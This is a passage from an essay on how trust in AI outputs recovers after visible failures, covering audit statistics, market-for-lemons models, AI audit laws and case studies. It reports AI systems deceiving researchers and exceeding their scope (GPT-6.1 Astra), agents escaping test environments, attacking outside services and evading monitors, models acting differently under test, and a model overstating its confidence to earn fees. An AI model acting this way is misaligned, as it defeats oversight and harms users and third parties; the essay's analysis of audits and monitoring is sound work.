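In the model, a known order of punishment, such as seniority, solves the problem. The most senior person in any group that skipped the tests would be punished first, so she would do hers. The next most senior would then be first in line for punishment, and so on down the list. Tenev doesn't test this with data on AI and describes that part of the paper as more speculative. His argument also depends on how easily a firm can discipline its staff. It would be weaker for lawyers, because a court can punish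 each of them separately.

### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

In the lending model, ignorance about land quality is useful because it can let a firm with bad land borrow for a good project. Not knowing that an AI output is wrong has no such benefit. A company that leaves an AI-drafted contract unchecked saves the price of the check but still bears the loss from any mistake.

Secrecy is therefore a worse remedy for AI than for banks. Dang and colleagues report that in 1933 New York's regulators stopped publishing state banks' balance sheets, while national regulators kept publishing those of national banks, and the state banks' deposits grew. During the crisis of 2007–08, the US central bank lent to banks without naming them, so that depositors wouldn't run from the weak ones. In the January 2012 draft of *Collateral Crises*, Gorton and Ordoñez also find that a government guarantee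 of collateral speeds up recovery more if lenders haven't inspected the collateral. An AI supplier that concealed its system's mistakes might keep its customers too, but they would go on losing $400 with each mistake. Concealment would help the customers only if the alarm was false, by saving them from needless checks.

The shock in the lending model also makes some of the land worse, whereas a visible AI failure may only reveal a fault that was already there. If the system had always been wrong about 5% of contracts, each unchecked output was losing the company $8.60 on average, while each checked output is worth $6.40. The company would think it was worse off, because its estimate of an output's value had fallen from $9.94 to $6.62, but it would actually have stopped losing money. If the system was sound, with an error rate of 0.2%, the same fall in trust costs the company $4.20 per output,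 because the checks lower an output's real value from $11.18 to $6.98.

Few people resell AI outputs or pledge them for loans. An analyst who uses a draft for her own work doesn't have to worry that a trading partner knows more about it than she does. She can decide based on her own expected losses, so the suspicion that can stop trade between banks shouldn't stop her work. This removes one of the forces that made the financial crisis so severe, but how much people check could still change suddenly. According to *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025), if learning has a fixed cost, even one person acting alone can hold a belief that stays steady apart from rare, sudden shifts.

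The fear of being less informed does return when someone sells AI output, as the credit-report firm does. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models such a market, in which sellers decide how carefully to verify their AI's work and customers can't see how careful they were. After a failure, a careful seller would want to prove that its reports were better than other sellers', whereas a company using AI for its own contracts only has to convince itself.

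Inspection can also restore confidence. In the lending model, a firm whose land turns out to be good gets its full loan, and in Europe the sounder banks kept their funding. Likewise, someone who checks an AI output and finds it correct can use it straight away. If the mistakes are confined to shipping companies' accounts, a bank can refuse those reports and keep buying the others. Such checks make a complete collapse less likely than in the market for mortgage bonds, where Dang and colleagues point out that nobody had invested in the means to value the collateral before the crisis. AI users could be in the same position if they had given up the skills and records they needed to tell good outputs from bad.

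## What audits can establish, and how fast

A bank manager who has read the newspaper story may still want credit reports if an analyst has checked the figures against the filings. Every firm he calls says its analysts do this, and careless firms' reports look the same as careful firms' reports, so he can judge each report only by what he thinks of the average report.

### How careful firms lose to careless ones

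In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen next. Say a careful firm's report is worth £100 to a bank and costs £70 to produce, while a careless firm's is worth £40 and costs £20. When half the firms are careful, an average report is worth £70, which just covers a careful firm's costs. If the story convinces banks that only 40% of firms are careful, they will pay no more than £64. The careful firms then lose money on every report, so they close or drop their checks, and soon only the £40 reports are left.

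This is adverse selection. It prevents worthwhile sales, since a bank would have paid £85 for a report that cost a careful firm £70 to produce. It can also start from a false belief, because the price falls when banks think there are fewer careful firms, even if they are wrong. An audit that identified the careful firms would let them charge what their reports are worth.

### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

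*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose when they can't see the quality of AI products. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a photograph showed skin cancer. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

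Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label. The label was high for every good system, but also for a third of the bad ones, because those did well in tests and badly in use. In earlier research, people working alone got about 55% of such decisions right, so the label should sometimes determine whether people use AI at all.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer, choosing at random | Choosing among systems with a high label |
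|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Participants with labels picked fewer bad systems and got about one more decision in ten right when three or six systems were bad. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But the labels did not reliably change how often people used AI. Across the groups with and without labels, participants handed 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were bad. They still handed over 33% when nine were bad, although most would have done better deciding alone.

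Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, and could see which was good. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, giving up nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own judgement, want to keep control or still distrust AI. If bank managers behave the same way, they will use an audit to find the sound firms, but those firms won't win back all the business they lost.

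The experiment tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, because prices were fixed and sellers couldn't leave. The bad systems were also unusually bad, since they were right only 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is much worse than random guessing. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been right, but a bank using a wrong debt figure usually doesn't get that feedback.

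### When the seller rates its own system

The bank could ask the AI system, or the company selling it, how likely each report is to be right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that knows its chance of success on each task and tells the user whether its confidence is high or low. The user then does the task herself or pays the agent a fee to do it, which the agent keeps even if it fails. She finds out how well the agent does only when she hires it.

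Honest reporting can't last in this model if the agent wants to earn fees. If a user believes every report, an agent that expects to fail can claim high confidence and collect the fee anyway. When it fails, she will blame bad luck, since even an honest agent sometimes fails when it is confident, so the agent isn't penalized for exaggerating. Once she suspects exaggeration, she trusts claims of high confidence less, even when they are justified.

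Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that reports like these would eliminate 68% of what users could have gained by delegating. Even for a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, 71% of that loss would remain, because the reports no longer distinguished easy tasks from hard ones.

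The 56% comes from a language model playing a game about fees, so it is weak evidence of how common exaggeration is among products on sale. A refund for failed work would also weaken the incentive to exaggerate, because the agent would no longer profit from tasks it expected to fail. But many AI suppliers do charge whether or not the output is right, which is a reason to want the estimate from someone who earns nothing from the sale.

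### Certificates that only some buyers understand

An honest certificate still has to change what people buy. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint without peer review, model two AI companies that each choose between a reliable system and a less reliable one. The reliable system is slower and costs more to run. Its maker can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users know what the certificate means. To the average buyer, the reliable system's advantage is

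share of users who understand the certificate × value of reliability − cost of waiting

If reliability is worth £10 per task and the wait costs £2, the reliable system's advantage is £8 when everyone understands the certificate and £3 when half do. If the reliable system costs £4 more per task to run, it is worth making, because users gain £8. But when fewer than 60% of users understand the certificate, the reliable system's maker earns less than it would by selling the unreliable one, even before paying for development and the certificate. Both companies may therefore sell unreliable systems although users would be better off if one company sold a reliable system, a situation Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap.

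The paper compares three remedies. A standard certificate format helps more users understand the certificate. A minimum standard removes the unreliable system from sale, which is sensible for medical advice but would also stop people from using a cheap, fast system for a staff newsletter. Liability makes unreliability expensive for the company and doesn't depend on users understanding anything, but it is unclear how it affects whether one company breaks away to offer a better product.

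The trap is probably less serious for credit reports, since banks employ people who can read an audit. Even for ordinary users, it may be less serious than the model predicts. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues made good use of a simple accuracy label, at least when bad systems weren't too common. Buyers who don't understand a certificate can also copy those who do.

### How many clean outputs make a certificate

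If an auditor draws k outputs at random and the true error rate is q, the chance that all of them are faultless is

(1 − q)^k

To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, an auditor needs to check enough outputs without finding an error that the chance of such a result would be at most 5% if the error rate were q. The number needed is roughly three divided by q. Lijo applies this standard calculation to an error rate of 0.85% (exactly 5/590), below which checking isn't worthwhile, and gets 352 clean audits.

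| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Hours, at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |
| 0.85% | 352 | 176 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 |

Twenty auditors working seven and a half hours a day could compare 352 credit reports with the filings in little more than a day. So speed isn't the main obstacle when auditors can compare an output with a record. But they can't finish checking a forecast of which companies will fail within two years until the two years are up, however many auditors there are.

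A good system can easily fail this test. If 0.2% of its reports contain faults, it has only a 49% chance of getting through 352 audits without one. The auditor could instead examine 558 reports and allow one fault, which gives the same 95% confidence and which the good system would pass 69% of the time. But the auditor has to choose the rule beforehand. Switching from the 352-report test to the 558-report test after finding a fault gives the system a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

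Auditors can identify a bad system much faster than they can confirm that a system is good. If 5% of reports contain a fault, the auditor will find the first one after checking about twenty reports on average, and the system has almost no chance of passing either test.

The bank manager from the earlier example needs fewer audits because he starts with stronger assumptions. He assumes that the system is either sound (faults in 0.2% of reports) or flawed (faults in 5%). Each clean audit multiplies the odds that the system is flawed by 0.95/0.998, so 66 of them cancel the effect of one mistake on his opinion. He can stop checking after 49, when the error rate he expects is back below 0.85%.

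But he has assumed that the error rate can't be 1%. An audit of 66 reports from a system that bad would find no errors 52% of the time, so he might conclude that it was sound. Auditing 352 reports takes longer because it doesn't rely on such an assumption. The extra time is small if many banks use the result. Fifty banks that each audited 66 reports would spend 1,650 hours, over nine times as long as one audit of 352.

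These numbers are correct only if the auditor catches every fault. People in the Microsoft Research study accepted nearly half of the wrong answers they examined. An auditor who missed half the faults would need about 700 apparently clean reports to support the same claim.

### When an audit result stops applying

The 352 drafts must also come from the right kind of work. Suppose 2% of the firm's reports are about shipping companies, and the system gets 10% of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.2%, so it has the same 49% chance of passing as before. The audit would include about seven shipping reports, which could easily all be correct. A bank that lends mainly to shipping companies would learn very little from the certificate, and would need an audit of 352 shipping reports.

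Updates cause a similar problem over time. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, considers AI agents that hire other agents listed in public directories. A provider can replace the model behind a listing without changing the listing, so a reliable agent can suddenly become unreliable. Mittal proposes that every certificate should name the version tested and carry an expiry date, and that a change of version should cancel the earlier evidence. This scheme works only if somebody discloses or detects the change. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test it.

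After an update, the safe rule for a certificate is to discard all evidence from the old audit, but a user who knows something about the update can keep part of it. If she was sure that the old version was sound and thinks there is a 20% chance that the update made it flawed, 27 clean audits of the new version will bring that chance below 6.25%.

Frequent updates make auditing hardest for small firms. A firm that sells 12,000 reports a month could audit the full sample of 352 reports after every monthly update and examine only 3% of its work. A firm that sells 300 a month has too few to fill the sample, so it would have to pool its reports with those of other small firms that gave the same system similar instructions and reported on similar companies.

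### What happened when auditors no longer worked for the polluter

An auditor who knows the arithmetic can still have a reason to find no faults. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits, but they chose and paid their own auditors. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but the average fee was about 24,000, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

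In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new audit system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned a bonus.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but 59% actually did. Across all pollutants, 29% of their reports falsely put a factory within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations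 on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

More frequent inspections had much less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the project, describes a separate trial that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

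The audit experiment changed the assignment, the pay and the re-measuring together, so we can't tell which mattered most. The regulator could also act on what it learned, and had temporarily cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment. An AI auditor's honest report might achieve less where nobody has such powers. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the behaviour of an AI system, on which two competent auditors may disagree. Still, if a credit-report firm picked its own auditor, its clients would have to trust the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

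Auditors can suffer from adverse selection too, if buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one and choose the cheaper. The Gujarat fees fit that pattern. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary, calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both writers have a commercial interest, as Desai's firm sells AI audits, but the Gujarat results support their worry.

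Mittal suggests that auditors publish each test, its settings and a full record of the results, so that anyone could rerun it. Auditors could also leave a deposit to compensate users if a rerun exposed an inflated result. Mittal concedes that this wouldn't catch an auditor who quietly picked easy tests, and that some tests cost too much to repeat.

### What laws require of AI developers

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It applies to developers of the most advanced models if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The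 law also regulates auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Neither California's nor New York's law on such models requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors and does not require developers to hire one.

An Illinois auditor will examine whether a developer has followed the law and whether its internal controls work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking companies to describe how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate it. These are catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass every year even if its model took debt figures from the wrong column. A bank would need a different audit to learn whether its credit reports were right.

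### What the companies have promised

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports that they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

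Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company and can watch it train and test its models. Anthropic's first is Faculty, a part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

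The companies and evaluators have also argued over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had removed anything major.

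By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Depending on the work, the evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished models, which is far more access than a customer could expect.

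The promised arrangements keep much of Gujarat's old system. The company chooses its evaluator, often pays it and can withhold some information from the public. Nobody assigns evaluators at random or repeats a fifth of their work. Evaluators may still be more honest than the Gujarat auditors, since many are non-profits with a reputation for candour to protect, but outsiders can't check this because they have no measurements like those the engineering colleges took in Gujarat.

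### Too few evaluators for the work

Demand for evaluators rose suddenly in the autumn of 2026. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small organisations, mostly non-profits, that had received little attention two months earlier. Nobody had settled who would pay them, what they could see or who they would report to.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company objected to how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

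Each review takes skilled people a long time. In one listed by METR, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Materials can also be expensive. To test whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, evaluators may have to bid against governments to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that public release was no longer the important barrier to harm. Evaluators will have more work if they also have to test models during training.

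Extra staff wouldn't solve the scientific problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that evaluators often learn little about how a model behaves outside the settings they tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. An auditor of credit reports has a much easier job because she can sample the same reports that banks will use and compare them with a reliable record.

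### Auditing before anything goes wrong

Audits can do more good if they come before the newspaper story. Suppose the manager who thought there was a 6.25% chance that the system was flawed sees 66 clean audits and then learns of one mistake. His estimate rises to only about 6%, instead of 62.5% without the audits. He then expects faults in 0.5% of reports, so he has no reason to start checking. The audits cost the same before the mistake as after it, but doing them earlier spares him the alarm. If the system is flawed, 66 audits have a 97% chance of revealing it before a bank loses money on a later report.

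Waiting to audit also creates a queue. Suppose a hundred credit-report firms each ask for 352 audits in the same week, and the country has twenty auditors. The work would take 117 working days, and rising audit prices could end some uses of AI in the meantime. If all hundred firms used the same system in the same way, one set of 352 audits could serve them all and would take under two days. Regular audits would let auditors establish beforehand which firms could share results.

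A standing audit doesn't protect users from every rush. When a failure follows an update, last month's certificate doesn't cover the new version, and every user will want a new certificate at once. The audit may also be the first to reveal a serious fault, and publishing it will then cause the alarm. That is still better than learning about the fault from a bad loan, though the reports already sent out will need checking. A fault that the auditor's test can't detect will be missed at every firm the auditor certifies, and those firms may have stopped doing their own checks because of the certificate.

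### What an insurer would add

Someone has to pay for audits even when nobody seems to need them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how German business owners dealt with a similar problem. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. A technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections weren't yet common. More than twenty entrepreneurs responded by founding an association that inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now test products from cars to medical devices.

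An inspector who also insures the boiler has a financial reason to find cracks, but an auditor who depends on the client's fees may lose money by reporting problems. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

The same reasoning could apply to credit reports. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 reports and pays £600 for each fault. It can expect claims of £12,000 from a sound system and £300,000 from a flawed one. At £40 an hour, 352 audits cost about £7,000, so the insurer has good reason to order them and to want accurate results. But if the banks trace only one fault in forty, expected claims fall to £300 or £7,500, and the audits would cost almost as much as the claims from a flawed system. Insurance, like liability, therefore gives little reason to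 look for faults that users rarely notice.

Boilers also tend to explode one at a time, so an association can pay for each accident out of many members' premiums. But if a hundred insured firms use the same AI model and it fails, they may all claim in the same month. An insurer would have to hold enough money to pay all those claims, limit how many of its clients used the same model, or exclude such failures from its policies.

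## What happened after visible failures

The table compares what happened after ten real failures, two of them in aviation.

| Case | What became visible | Who stopped what | Inspection | Length of stop | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, August 2026 | Its agents had attacked another company | OpenAI paused some training | OpenAI's own | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Sales grew |
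| OpenAI training, September 2026 | A model had reached the internet | OpenAI paused training of its top models | OpenAI's own | 11 days | Sales continued |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | It exceeded its instructions in tests | OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI's own | Seven weeks until a successor | Successor released |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | A way around its safeguards | Anthropic withdrew it after a government order | Anthropic's and the government's | About 18 days | Returned |
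| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | A car dragged an injured woman | California suspended permits, then Cruise stopped nationwide | Outside lawyers and engineers | Permanent | A rival grew |
| Zillow home-buying, 2021 | Large losses on houses | Zillow closed the business | Zillow's own | Permanent | Its free price estimates continued |
| Deloitte report, 2025 | Invented references | Nobody stopped using AI | An academic checked references | None | Deloitte expanded its use of AI |
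| Court filings, since 2023 | Invented cases | Courts punished individual lawyers | Judges and opponents look up cases | None | Continued |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | Authorities grounded the fleet | Redesign and new approval | 20 months in the US | Returned |
| Boeing 737 MAX 9, 2024 | A panel blew out in flight | US authorities grounded 171 planes | Each plane | About three weeks | Returned |

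Of the ten cases, only Cruise's driverless service and Zillow's home-buying ended for good, and the owner made the final decision in both. None of the ten involved large numbers of users choosing to give up a product.

### OpenAI stopped training but kept selling

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which to restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

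OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the attack and early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI might have slowed down because of that evidence even without the attack.

Like the analyst who checks only turnover and debt, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring before the attack on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's own use of advanced models and its most advanced training runs. Brunnermeier recounts that the attack instead began in an evaluation of the models' hacking skills.

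The new monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which models of a certain capability use tools. Automated detectors check each step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If a serious alarm goes off and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for monitored runs, a modest burden compared with the credit-report firm's half-hour checks.

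The August repairs didn't close every gap. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months and links it to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

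OpenAI concluded from these tests that agents had no easy route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors. This leaves open whether they could get out by a harder route or in view of the monitors, and it rests on OpenAI's own account. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they hadn't verified this.

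Customers kept their access throughout the pauses, and OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at about the time the September pause began. The pauses therefore show how a developer responds when its own tests go wrong, but very little about what users do when they lose trust.

### A release cancelled before anyone could use it

Late in September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites press reports that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

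Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) lists improvements in slides, spreadsheets, complex professional work and cost. Customers can't tell from these whether the new model stays within its instructions better than the cancelled one did.

In this case the inspection came before the release, and the fault never reached a customer. But the seller did the inspection itself, and it had a reason to hurry because its rival Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. Brunnermeier also warns that some models have behaved differently when they detected signs of a test, in experiments designed to provoke this. If a model can do this, passing a test before release is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

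### A model withdrawn by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone's access to both models that evening. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* says the Department of Commerce issued the order. The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

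Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 was especially dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it reports that government researchers tested its safeguards and found them very strong.

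The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Users still wanted Fable 5 after it returned. A week after the return, Anthropic planned to end access through ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use. Users objected, and Anthropic extended their access until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Online complaints don't measure demand, but people who had lost faith in the model would hardly have complained about losing access to it. They had little reason to lose faith, since the reported weakness concerned what an attacker could do with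 Fable 5, not how often it gave ordinary users wrong answers.

### Stopping without a new failure

Anthropic also had incidents in the summer of 2026, when its models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. It temporarily halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. In a separate evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Brunnermeier reports that the agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

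On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new top model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

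Amodei said that the pause had freed staff to find and remove more than 18,000 weaknesses in the company's internal systems. We don't know how serious they were, so we can't say how much safer this made Anthropic. But the weaknesses had presumably gone unnoticed for some time, and a company under less pressure to ship has more time to look for them.

### Why Cruise never came back

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

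Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars weren't safe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. Officials said the company hadn't shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars and changed their software. Its chief executive resigned in November.

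Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy to investigate. The engineers found that the car had misjudged the kind of collision it had been in. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. They concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but that internet problems had interfered and nobody had pointed out the dragging.

The software fault was fairly specific, and Cruise could repair it. Restoring confidence in the company's honesty was harder, because regulators depend on companies to tell them about faults they can't see for themselves. When a company conceals a fault, regulators have to question everything else it has told them, as well as the safety of the car.

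In 2024 Cruise returned to a few cities with people at the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident therefore wasn't the only cause, but a pause of more than a year is especially damaging when rivals keep driving and improving.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept running driverless taxis in San Francisco the whole time. It was selling about 150,000 rides a week by October 2024 and reported more than 400,000 a week in early 2026. Its cars used different software from Cruise's, and passengers could tell the two companies apart, so Cruise's failure gave them little reason to avoid Waymo.

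### One use closed and another left open

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its algorithms helped decide how much to offer. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it had written down the value of its houses by $304 million and would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

People still dispute why Zillow's home-buying business failed. Its chief executive said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. Press reports and a shareholder lawsuit claimed that managers had deliberately raised offers above the algorithm's estimates to buy more houses. A few weeks before the closure, Zillow had also stopped making new offers because it couldn't renovate houses fast enough. Competitors that bought houses in much the same way carried on, so Zillow's failure doesn't prove that algorithms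 can't price houses well enough for this kind of business.

A company that buys houses can lose money even if its estimates are right on average, because sellers may know more about their houses than it does. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and the company offers what its algorithm estimates, $285,000 for one and $315,000 for the other. The first owner refuses and the second accepts. The algorithm's average error is zero, but the company loses $15,000 on the only house it buys. This is a form of adverse selection, which any buyer of houses faces. Nobody has shown how much of Zillow's loss it explains.

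Like the company that dropped AI for invoices but kept it for contracts, Zillow gave up only one use of its house price estimates. It stopped relying on them to buy houses but kept publishing them for free. Someone browsing the site loses little if an estimate is 5% too high, but a company with thousands of houses may lose hundreds of millions of dollars from the same kind of error.

### A refund and a larger order

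In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on an automated system that penalises people on benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the government published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte corrected the report in October, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee, a little under A$100,000. The department said that the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. In the same week, Anthropic and Deloitte announced that Deloitte would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

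The original report listed 141 sources. Confirming that they existed would have taken 23.5 hours at ten minutes each, or A$4,700 at A$200 an hour. Even ignoring the damage to Deloitte's reputation, the check was worthwhile if it had more than about a 5% chance of preventing the refund. If the firm could catch such mistakes this cheaply, it had no reason to give up AI. However, its order for more AI is not evidence that it now makes those checks.

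The correction was also narrower than the audit a worried client might want. Anyone can look up whether a book exists, but it takes much longer to confirm that a real source supports the sentence citing it, and longer still to judge whether the recommendations are sound.

### Lawyers who still file invented cases

In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) explains that the lawyer's review didn't catch them because it couldn't distinguish real citations from invented ones. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000 in total, and newspapers around the world reported it.

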